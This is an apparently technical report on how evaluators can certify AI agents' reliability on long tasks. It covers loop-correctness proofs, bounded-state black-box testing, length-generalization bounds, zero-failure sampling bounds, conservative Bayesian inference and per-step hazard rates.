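The results show that a few examples can be misleading. In the Grid problem, the program that the software inferred from two examples did not always finish, while the one it inferred from three was correct. In Hall-A, the programs inferred from two, three and four examples always finished but did not always reach the goal, while the one inferred from five always did. Five examples were enough to infer a correct program for all of the 31 problems except Childsnack and D-Return. An evaluator who looked only at the examples would have had no reason to distinguish the incorrect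 programs from the correct ones.

Language models can now write such programs too. Using a model to plan each task separately is expensive, since the number of calls grows at least in proportion to the length of the plan. Stein and colleagues (2025) therefore set a limit of $150 for each type of problem and tested only some of the available benchmark problems. Silver and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 write a single Python program for all tasks of a given type, and gave it error reports when the program failed on a training task. Once written, such a program costs almost nothing to run on a task of any size.

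An evaluator can also read the program. If it has only succeeded on the training tasks, then, like a plan from Levesque's planner, it is known to work only on the sizes somebody tried. But if the program is simple enough, a checker like Fang and colleagues' can prove that it works for all sizes. The certificate then covers the program but not the model that wrote it, which may well write a faulty program next time.

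### Loops that work most of the time

All these proofs assume that actions have the effects given in the description of the world. Treszkai and Belle (2019), in *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains*, allow actions to fail by chance. They start with a robot that has to go from end A of a corridor to end B and back. The plan "Go right until you see B, then left until you see A" works for a corridor of any length. If the robot can slip or drop things, there may be no plan that works every time, so they look for one that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability.

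Their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the runs that reach the goal, including runs that go around a loop many times. Suppose that an attempt to repair a file succeeds with probability 0.5, destroys the file with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves everything as it was, so that the agent tries again. The chance of eventual success is

$$0.5+0.4\times0.5+0.4^2\times0.5+\dots=\frac{0.5}{1-0.4}\approx0.83$$

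The algorithm can find this number without following the loop forever. After each new piece of the plan, it updates lower and upper limits on the chance of success. It accepts the plan once the lower limit reaches the required probability, and rejects it once the upper limit falls below that probability.

The resulting certificate covers runs of unlimited length, but only if the probabilities are known and stay the same from one pass to the next. The second condition is doubtful for a language-model agent. Even if a failed repair leaves the file unchanged, the agent then has a longer record of failed attempts to read, which might help or mislead it.

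### Testing a black box with limited memory

An evaluator who cannot read the agent's plan can rely instead on a limit on the agent's memory. In 1956 Edward Moore published a study of what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. The machine has finitely many internal states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and next input together determine its next state. Moore showed that no finite experiment can distinguish one machine from all others, because some larger machine would have produced the same results. But a finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and can always return the machine to its starting state.

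For example, an agent that looks after a program might see one of two inputs at each step: F, a failing test, or P, all tests passing. It should make a repair after every F and wait after every P. In a common variant of Moore's machines, the output depends on the latest input as well as on the state. A machine of this kind needs only one state here, because it doesn't have to remember anything. A faulty agent that makes $k$ repairs in a row and then ignores the next failing test needs at least $k+1$ states, because it has to keep track of how many repairs it has just made, from 0 to $k$.

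Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent has at most $m$ states. If the agent responds correctly to $m$ failing tests in a row, it has passed through $m+1$ states, counting the one it started in, so it must have been in some state twice. It will then repeat the same cycle of repairs for as long as the tests keep failing, so checking $m$ steps is enough to cover runs of failing tests of every length.

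But this covers only unbroken series of failing tests. Another agent might ignore a failing test only after a particular sequence, such as FPPFPF. To rule out every fault that $m$ states allow, the evaluator has to try all sequences of $m$ observations. There are 1,024 of these for $m=10$, about a million for $m=20$, and about a trillion for $m=40$.

Tsun Chow published a more general method in 1978, for testing whether software behaves like a given design. Suppose that the design has $n$ states and accepts $p$ different inputs, and that the software has at most $m$ states, where $m$ is at least $n$. Each test first brings the software to a particular state of the design and tries an input there. It then adds a sequence of up to $m-n$ arbitrary inputs, in case the software has extra states that the design lacks. Finally, it adds inputs whose outputs reveal which state the software is in.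 The number of tests is at most

$$n^2\,p^{\,m-n+1}$$

For a design with 5 states and 10 inputs, this is 250 tests if the software has no extra states, 2,500 if it may have one, and 25 million if it may have five. Each extra state that the evaluator cannot rule out multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs.

In the worst case, no choice of tests avoids this growth. Moore had already described machines that work like combination locks. Such a machine behaves normally unless it receives one particular sequence of inputs, and each wrong input sends it back to the start of the sequence. A lock with $m$ states has about $p^{m-1}$ possible combinations, and a tester who skips one cannot rule out the machine that has it.

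Chow's method requires a complete design to compare the software with. *Black Box Checking* (1999), by Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis, gives a method that needs only a property the system should have and a limit on its number of states. The method builds a model of the system from experiments and checks whether the model has the property. If the model lacks it, the method runs a sequence that violates the property on the real system, which either reveals a fault or shows where the model is wrong. If the model has the property, the method tests whether the system matches the model. The number of these tests grows exponentially with the gap between the model's size and the limit.

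A known limit on the number of states also lets an evaluator who cannot inspect them prove that a run will never end. If a deterministic system and its surroundings have at most $m$ combined states, a run that is still going after $m$ steps must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat forever.

### Whether the assumption fits language-model agents

Any agent that runs on a real computer has finitely many states, but far too many for these methods. Suppose a model can read 200,000 tokens at a time and there are 100,000 different tokens. The text it reads can then take about $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and an agent that can also write files has even more memory. Ruling out every fault that so many states allow would take more testing than anyone could ever finish. The agent's outputs are also partly random, so even a single test would need many repetitions.

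Far fewer states may affect the agent's behavior. Most details of a long transcript probably don't affect whether the agent makes another repair. But an evaluator would need evidence for this, and the tests can't provide it, because an agent with a rare fault in its unused states would pass the same tests.

A more promising approach is to limit the agent's memory by design. The software around the model could begin every repair with an empty transcript and give the model only the program and one failing test. The model would then have no record of how many repairs it had made, so the count could not cause it to give up after 1,000. An evaluator could rule out this kind of failure by reading the surrounding software and checking that the count does not reach the model in another way, such as through comments the model leaves in the program or a log file that grows with every repair.

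Limiting the agent's memory removes failures that come from a long history, but it does not show that the agent can repair every program it might meet. The program can be of any size, and the thousandth repair may be harder because of what the earlier ones did to the code. An agent that forgets its earlier attempts may also repeat the same mistake.

### How long the examples have to be

Machine-learning researchers study a similar question called length generalization, meaning success on inputs longer than any in the training examples. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training examples must be before a learner can get inputs of every length right. Their learner sees the correct yes-or-no answer for every string of zeros and ones up to some length, and must then produce a rule that is correct for all strings.

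The best method, they prove, is to choose the simplest rule that fits all the examples. It is best in the sense that no other method can guarantee success with shorter examples for rules of a given complexity. The length it needs has a simple description. Let $\mathcal F_c$ be the set of rules whose complexity is at most $c$. Then the necessary length is

$$N(\mathcal F_c)=\min\{n:\text{any two different rules in }\mathcal F_c\text{ disagree on some input of length}\le n\}$$

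With shorter examples, two different rules could fit all of them, and the learner would have no way to tell which was right.

An evaluator can use the same number. If the correct rule and the agent's rule both belong to $\mathcal F_c$, and the agent is right on every input up to length $N(\mathcal F_c)$, then it is right on inputs of every length. This follows because any two different rules in $\mathcal F_c$ disagree on at least one input up to that length.

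For finite-state machines with at most $c$ states, Chen and colleagues give a sufficient length of $2c-2$. With ten states, an evaluator could check all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 digits. With 50 states, the length is only 98, but there are about $6\times10^{29}$ strings.

For some kinds of rule, no algorithm can calculate how long the examples must be. One such kind is the context-free grammar, a set of rules for building strings that computer scientists use to describe the nested structure of programming languages. For any $c$, there are only finitely many grammars of size up to $c$, so some length is enough to tell apart any two that describe different strings. If an algorithm could compute such a length from $c$, we could determine whether any two grammars describe the same strings by comparing them on all strings up to that length. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can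 determine this, so no algorithm can compute the length either.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a computable limit on the length exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions give the same rule. An evaluator who relies on such a limit therefore has to assume that the agent's behavior belongs to a class for which such an algorithm exists.

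The limit $c$ must also come from outside the tests. Chen and colleagues discuss a stricter kind of learner, which must announce when it has found the correct rule and never be wrong about this. Such a learner fails even if it knows that only finitely many strings have the answer "yes", because a string longer than any it has seen might also have that answer. It can succeed if it is given an upper limit on the rule's complexity and the class has a computable length.

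### Limits for transformers

Chen and colleagues' main results concern C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs work by counting. It can express everything that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can compute with finite-precision numbers. The simplest class they study has a single layer and contains rules of the form

$$a\cdot(\text{number of ones})-b\cdot n-d>0$$

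where $n$ is the length of the input. With $a=2$, $b=1$ and $d=0$, for example, the rule says that more than half the digits are ones. If $a$, $b$ and $d$ are whole numbers no larger than $T$ in size, examples of length proportional to $T^2$ are enough. Roughly, this is because two rules can require proportions of ones that differ by as little as about $1/T^2$, and it may take an input of about length $T^2$ to bring out so small a difference.

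For a class of two-layer programs, the limit is $T^{O(K)}$, where $K$ is the number of counting conditions in the first layer. The exponent grows at most in proportion to $K$. If it were exactly $K$ and $T$ were 10, the examples would need to be about 1,000 long for three conditions and ten billion long for ten. So even these small programs can require impractically long tests.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) also derives limits for networks with one and two layers. In these results, a transformer succeeds on longer inputs when shorter training inputs can reproduce its internal behavior on the longer ones.

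These theorems give some reason to expect that simple methods carry over to longer inputs. But using them to certify a trained model would be a mistake, because Chen and colleagues' learner chooses the simplest rule that fits its examples, and a trained network may not. They acknowledge that finding the simplest rule is intractable in general, and they study this learner partly to avoid the complications of how networks really learn. A network could learn a correct rule for short inputs together with exceptions for long ones, and its full rule would then be much more complex than the one the evaluator assumed. The limit on complexity has to hold for the rule the network follows, regardless of how complex the task is.

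Experiments are consistent with this worry. Chen and colleagues note that transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks but not others, and that the result can depend on how the input is written or whether the model has room for intermediate steps. The theorems also concern a single yes-or-no answer to a single input, whereas an agent repairing a program takes many actions, and each one changes what it sees next.

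### Learning what a black box can do

The methods so far try to establish that an agent's behavior is correct. An evaluator could instead use tests to build a description of what the agent can do, then reason from it to longer tasks. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) developed a method for this in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*. Their example is a video game in which a player must defeat a monster and use a key to escape through a door. The agent's basic actions are keystrokes, which tell a user very little about what the agent can achieve.

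The method first gives the agent random tasks in a simulator and records the states the agent passes through. It translates these states into terms a user would understand, such as "the monster is alive" or "the player is next to the monster". Each change from one description to another becomes a possible capability. The method then replaces particular objects with variables, so that "defeats the monster in cell 5" becomes "defeats the monster in the cell where it is".

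A few recorded runs are not enough to show which conditions a capability requires. If the player held the key every time it defeated the monster, the runs don't show whether it needed the key. For each capability and each term in the vocabulary, there are three possibilities: the term must be true, must be false, or makes no difference. The method treats the capability's effects in the same way. It then looks for a sequence of states that the agent could pass through if one possibility holds but not if another does, and asks the agent to pass through it.

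This makes the number of queries manageable. With five capabilities and ten terms, there are 100 questions, half about conditions and half about effects. Each has three possible answers, so there are $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, possible descriptions. But the method settles the questions one at a time by comparing pairs of answers. This takes at most three queries per question, so 300 queries are enough.

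A correct description could support a certificate for tasks of every length. Suppose the evaluator established through queries that, whenever a program has a fault, the agent can remove one in a single pass without adding any. The number of faults would then fall with each pass, so the proof for loops would cover programs with any number of faults.

The method can establish such a fact only under strong assumptions. Verma and colleagues require that the agent and its surroundings be deterministic and that the agent observe the complete state. The evaluator also needs a simulator and a suitable vocabulary. If no term in the vocabulary refers to how long the agent has been working, the description of the agent that gives up after 1,000 steps will wrongly imply that it can always remove another fault. Adding the term "has taken more than 1,000 steps" would let the method find the problem, but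 the evaluator would have to suspect a limit of about that size first.

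## How much a sample of test tasks can establish

The methods in the last section assume something about the agent, such as a limit on its memory. Random sampling instead assumes that the evaluator draws the test tasks at random from the population in question. The results then support a claim only about the proportion of tasks in that population that the agent fails. For example, the evaluator may learn that the agent fails on at most 1% of the tasks, but not which ones.

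### The bound for a perfect record

Suppose an agent makes one run at each of $n$ randomly drawn tasks and passes them all. An agent that fails on a fraction $e$ of the population would do this with probability $(1-e)^n$, and a worse agent would do it less often. Once this probability is 5% or less, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $e$:

$$(1-e)^n\le 0.05\quad\text{exactly when}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

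To claim a failure rate of at most 10%, the evaluator needs 29 passes. For 1% the number is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. When the claimed maximum failure rate $e$ is small, the evaluator needs roughly $3/e$ passes, so lowering $e$ by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many tasks.

The 95% describes the procedure and is not the probability that this particular agent is good enough. If an evaluator tested 1,000 agents that each failed on 1.1% of tasks, about 37 of them would pass all 299 test tasks and be wrongly certified.

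Agents with an acceptable failure rate often fail the test. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. Even one with a failure rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. An evaluator who expects an occasional failure can instead plan for 473 tasks and allow one failure, which supports the same claim.

### Three hundred tasks in every length band

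METR publishes the task lengths at which it predicts that agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but not 99%. In January 2026, one of the main contributors to METR's original paper on these time horizons said that a 99% figure would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. They gave no derivation, but the number almost exactly matches the 299 tasks of the zero-failure bound. That bound applies only if the agent fails none of the tasks, and an agent with a 1% failure rate will fail three out of 300 on average, so 300 is a minimum. The original paper used only about 170 tasks across all lengths.

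The same author wants far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% are broken or unfair, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% time horizon of every model is zero. Even 1% is too many for a 299-task test, because a flawless agent would have only a 5% chance of passing every task. Faults that hide failures damage a certificate more. If the grader accepts half of all failed attempts, passing all 299 tasks shows only that the agent fails on at most about 2% of tasks.

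The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set may leave out the kind that the agent would fail in real use. More precisely, the bound holds when the tasks are drawn at random from the population that the certificate covers. METR's tasks were not drawn at random from any population of real work. Its staff mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, and the author concedes that the population behind them is not well defined. A perfect score on 300 such tasks would be good evidence about other tasks that METR might have built. Applying that evidence to the work that users bring requires a further argument about how similar that work is to METR's tasks.

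### Populations with no longest task

The derivation of the bound doesn't limit how long a task can be, so a finite sample can support a claim about a population of tasks with no maximum length. Suppose that half of the programs users bring for repair have one fault, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. The number of faults has no maximum, but an evaluator can still draw programs from this population, and 299 passes would certify a success rate of at least 99% across all of it.

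But as with the weighted success rate, the claim can be true of an agent that fails on every long task. Only one program in 256 has more than eight faults, so an agent that fails on all of those and no others has a failure rate of 0.4% and a 31% chance of completing all 299 test tasks.

The evaluator also has to wait for every run to finish, and some may never finish. To avoid waiting indefinitely, they can set a cut-off and count any run that reaches it as a failure. The certificate then covers how often the agent finishes before the cut-off. It also holds for how often the agent finishes at all, though it may understate that rate.

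The other option is to leave long tasks out of the test. Say that 2% of all tasks are too long to test, and that the agent passes 299 tasks drawn from the remaining 98%. The evaluator can then certify an overall success rate of

$$0.98\times 0.99+0.02\times 0\approx 0.97$$

The zero is there because the agent attempted no long tasks, so it may be able to complete all of them or none. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the share of long tasks. If they learned it from the same sample, by drawing 305 tasks and setting six long ones aside, they should count those six as failures, which lowers the certified rate to about 96%.

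Evaluators must decide which tasks are long without looking at the agent's results. If they set aside every task the agent had not finished by the cut-off, they would hide its failures, just as they would by excluding the runs in which it gave up.

A small share of tasks can also account for a large share of the work. If the short tasks take a human expert one hour on average and the long ones take 100, the 2% of tasks that are long make up two-thirds of the hours. An evaluator who cares about the long tasks could raise the cut-off and draw 299 tasks from them alone. But since the long tasks have no maximum length, some of them will exceed the new cut-off too.

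### When failures must be very rare

Safety engineers knew how much testing the zero-failure bound requires long before anyone tested AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system at that limit fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

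They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

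Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They attribute this to the order in which faults appear. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them early and then search for faults that matter less and less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

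The best-known figures come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

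That is the best case, since real cars will sometimes cause deaths. If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating this rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference from human drivers would take 11 billion miles if the cars were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. For injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human record.

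AI agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, since evaluators can run thousands of copies at once if they can pay for them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument after 20 years and noted that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test environment and the grader are trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, below which nobody could certify a failure rate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

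### The chance that the next tasks all succeed

A user about to give an agent a long series of tasks may care more about the chance that it completes them all than about its failure rate. An evaluator can estimate this chance directly with Bayesian statistics. They first state how likely they consider each possible success rate (the prior), then update the prior with the test results.

A common choice is the uniform prior, on which every success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $n$ successes in $n$ tasks, the updated density is $(n+1)p^n$. The chance that the next $m$ tasks all succeed is then

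$$\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)p^n\,dp=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 299 passes, an agent has a 99.7% chance of passing the next task, a 50% chance of passing all of the next 300, and a 9% chance of passing all of the next 3,000. The chance of passing all of the next $m$ tasks tends to zero as $m$ grows.

For $m=1$ the formula gives $(n+1)/(n+2)$, known as the rule of succession. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to methods of developing software. A method that has produced five successful systems out of five still has a one in seven chance of failing on the next. The same caution applies to a company whose last five agents were all reliable. The uniform prior still gives an estimate when a few tests fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses this prior to estimate how often a car's sensors miss a hazard. The estimate starts at one half and moves toward the observed rate as results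 come in.

Littlewood and Strigini derive a similar rule for a system that runs continuously. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. A tester who starts with no relevant knowledge and wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure has to test for a billion hours.

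These chances tend to zero because the prior gives no weight to the possibility that the agent never fails. Suppose instead that the evaluator gives this possibility a weight $w$ and spreads the rest evenly over all success rates. After $n$ passes, the probability that the agent never fails is

$$\frac{w(n+1)}{wn+1}$$

The chance that the agent completes all of the next $m$ tasks stays above this number, however large $m$ is. With $w=10\%$ and 299 passes, the number is 97%. So a finite test seems to support a claim about an endless series of tasks.

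The conclusion depends heavily on how the prior spreads the remaining probability over failure rates, as well as on $w$. An even spread puts most of it on agents that fail often, and 299 passes rule those out. An evaluator might instead think that an imperfect agent fails on one task in 10,000. Such an agent would pass all 299 tasks 97% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes it from a perfect one. The table gives the probability, after 299 passes, that the agent never fails.

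| Prior weight on "never fails" | If not, any success rate is equally likely | If not, it fails on 1 task in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 75.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 23.1% | 0.1% |

In the right-hand column, the evaluator's belief barely changes. Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing when they looked for a prior that would let someone conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of the examples that worked, the person had to start by giving the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

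Most of the confidence that a system never fails therefore has to come from evidence other than passed tests. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that aircraft software certification implicitly works this way, because strict development standards give people confidence that the software has no faults, and a low chance of failure follows from that. For an AI agent, a proof about the loop that surrounds the model could justify some confidence that the loop never fails, but nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that the model never makes a mistake.

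### Assuming the worst prior

Few evaluators could defend an exact prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the part they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". They then use the prior that leads to the least favorable conclusion among all those that fit this statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Suppose that an evaluator believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious target $\epsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most $e$, which is larger. In the worst case, a system that meets the target only just meets it, which makes it as likely as possible to fail the test. A system that misses the target has a failure rate just above $e$, which makes it as likely as possible to pass. After $n$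 passes, the evaluator's confidence that the failure rate is acceptable should therefore be at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-e)^n}$$

Suppose an agent's target failure rate is 0.1% and the claim is that its failure rate is at most 1%. An evaluator who starts out 90% confident that the agent meets the target needs 83 passes to reach 95% confidence in the claim. One who starts at 50% needs 326, and one who starts at 10% needs 569. The classical figure, 299, is between the first two of these.

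The same happens with self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a death would show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. RAND's figure was 275 million. No number of miles lets either assessor conclude that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because their stated beliefs don't distinguish among cars that are at least that safe.

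The conservative method is much more demanding once failures occur. Zhao and colleagues compare how many miles different methods require to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers when 43 deaths occur during the test. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the uniform prior 6.4 billion. The conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence that the target is met.

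They also consider changes to the manufacturer's software, which correspond to giving an AI agent a new model or harness. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain it is no worse, about 19 million miles of its own if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The last figure exceeds what the old version needed because the assessor had direct reasons to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison.

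Conservative methods can also predict performance on a series of future tasks. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines evidence that software has no faults with evidence about how often it fails. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends such predictions to software that has already failed in testing. If there have been no failures, then as $m$ grows, the worst-case chance that the next $m$ uses all succeed falls toward the lowest defensible probability that the software has no faults. After even one failure, that chance falls toward zero, because software that has failed must have a fault.

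One practical response is to certify only a limited number of future tasks at a time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a manufacturer deploys cars in stages. At each stage, a conservative calculation gives the chance of getting through a fixed period without failure, and safe driving in that period strengthens the prediction for the next. An agent's operator could similarly certify more tasks as the agent passes more of them. Under the uniform prior, 299 passes give a 91% chance that the next 30 tasks all succeed, and 2,999 passes give the same chance for the next 300.

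### Repeated runs and error bars

All these calculations assume independent results, but repeated runs of the same task, such as METR's six, are not independent. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

To see what the extra runs are worth, suppose that the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. The variance of a single run at a random task is $1/4$. Of this, $1/6$ comes from differences between tasks and $1/12$ from chance within a task. Averaging six runs reduces only the second part:

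$$\frac16+\frac16\times\frac1{12}=\frac{13}{72}$$

The variance is then about 72% of the original, so 600 runs on 100 tasks estimate the success rate about as precisely as one run on each of 138 tasks would.

An error bar on a test score can therefore describe two different kinds of uncertainty. In this example, the 95% interval is about 2 percentage points either way for the score the agent would get if it attempted the same 100 tasks again. The interval is about 8 points either way for the agent's performance on other tasks from the same population, so a certificate about that population must be based on this wider interval.

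METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own results and recalculating the estimate for each. It estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 explanation, METR warns against caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the estimates for individual models, because different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But resampling cannot show whether the tasks resemble the work users have in mind.

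### Passes with a common cause

Different tasks can also share a cause of success or failure. Suppose that 299 repair tasks come from 30 codebases, and that an agent either completes all the tasks from a codebase or fails them all. The evaluator then has 30 independent results rather than 299, and a perfect record supports a failure rate of at most 9.5% instead of 1%. An evaluator who has seen no failures cannot tell from the results whether failures come in clusters.

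*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds this kind of doubt to conservative Bayesian inference. Its model has two unknowns, the chance that a run fails and the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The assessor states how likely they think it is that results cluster, and the method again finds the worst case.

If the assessor has any doubt that test results are independent, a long record without failures can end up lowering confidence. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As the passes accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls. In the worst case, every result repeats the one before, so a thousand passes provide no more evidence than one. The longer the perfect record, the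 more plausible this becomes compared with an ordinary system that sometimes fails. Salako and Zhao say it could happen if the tests are too easy or the grader is missing failures.

Giving some weight to "never fails" prevents the decline but still limits how confident the assessor can become. If they are 70% sure that the system has no faults and give a 10% chance to clustering, their confidence can never exceed about $0.7/(0.7+0.1)$, or 87.5%. A few isolated failures can help, because they rule out the case in which every result repeats the last. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty with enough further passes. Instead of waiting for an AI agent to fail, an evaluator can submit some solutions that they know to be wrong and check that the grader rejects them. This rules out at least one other explanation for a perfect record, that the grader accepts everything.

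### Deciding when to stop

The figure of 299 also assumes that the evaluator chose the number of tasks beforehand. Suppose the evaluator plans to run 299 tasks but, after seeing exactly one failure, extends the test to 473 tasks, where one failure is allowed. An agent with a 1% failure rate then has a 7.6% chance of passing, even though its chance under either rule alone is at most 5%. If the evaluator instead starts over after every failure and reports only the final streak, any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass. An agent that fails on 2% of tasks would need about 21,000 tasks on average to produce 299 passes in a row.

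Testing several versions has a similar effect. If a company tries five versions of an agent on separate samples of 299 tasks, and each version has a failure rate of 1%, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them completes every task in its sample.

Evaluators can stop early without misleading anyone if they use a test designed for repeated checking, such as Genin and Kelly's, though such tests generally need more data to support the same claim. The reason for stopping doesn't affect the result of a Bayesian calculation, as long as the evaluator counts every result, including the failures before the final streak of successes.

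Repairing an agent between tests also weakens the evidence from those tests. If an evaluator changes an agent's prompt after a failure and the agent then passes the same task, that task no longer counts as a random draw, because the evaluator chose the prompt with it in mind. METR avoids this by adjusting the software around a model on a small set of development tasks and measuring the result on a separate, larger set. Passes from before the repair also become weaker evidence, because a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. They see no way to become confident that a fix did no harm except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

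## From reliability per step to success on long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators can test only a few of them. Single steps are much cheaper. If a long task is a chain of short steps, an evaluator could measure how often the agent gets one step right and calculate how often it would complete the chain.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest calculation assumes that any error ruins the run and that the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, regardless of earlier steps. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes 1,000 steps in about 37% of runs and 10,000 steps in about one run in 22,000.

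Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent completes at a given success rate $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, the task can be 69 steps long at $p=0.99$, 693 at $p=0.999$ and 6,931 at $p=0.9999$. The last two agents would be hard to tell apart on a test of 100 single steps, since the weaker one has a 90% chance of a perfect score. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

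Testing single steps also saves less work than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that an agent completes 1,000-step tasks at least 99% of the time. By the zero-failure bound, that takes 299 flawless runs, or 299,000 steps. If the evaluator tests single steps instead, they have to show an error rate of at most about one in 100,000, which takes about 298,000 flawless steps. In general, $N$ flawless steps certify a success rate over $n$ steps of

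$$0.05^{\,n/N}$$

This is 97% for a task a hundredth as long as the whole test, 74% for a task a tenth as long, and 5% for a task of the same length. Testing single steps is still more convenient because the evaluator can run them all at once.

Most tasks also mix several types of step. If a task has $n_j$ steps of type $j$, each with error rate $h_j$, the chance of success is the product of the terms $(1-h_j)^{n_j}$. Consider a job with 990 file edits, which go wrong once in 100,000 times, and ten database changes, which go wrong once in 20. The agent completes it about 59% of the time, and almost all the failures come from the database changes. A random sample of 100 steps from this job would include only about one database change. The evaluator therefore has to know how many steps of each type a long task contains, and may miss a type that occurs only in long tasks.

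### When the chance of failure changes

The chance of failure may also change during a run. Let $h_i$ be the hazard rate at step $i$, the chance that the run fails there given that it has not failed before. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-h_i)$$

If no $h_i$ equals 1, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the hazard rates have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, the chance of never failing is zero, because $1-h\le e^{-h}$ and so the chance of getting through the first $n$ steps is at most $e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_n)}$, which tends to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazard rates after some step add up to less than 1, so the agent has some chance of never failing after that step. It also has some chance of getting through the finitely many steps before that.

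A hazard rate that falls toward zero is therefore not enough. If $h_i=1/(i+1)$, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero, whereas with $h_i=1/(i+1)^2$ it never drops below one half. To succeed in at least 90% of runs at every length, an agent needs hazard rates that add up to no more than about 0.105 over an endless run.

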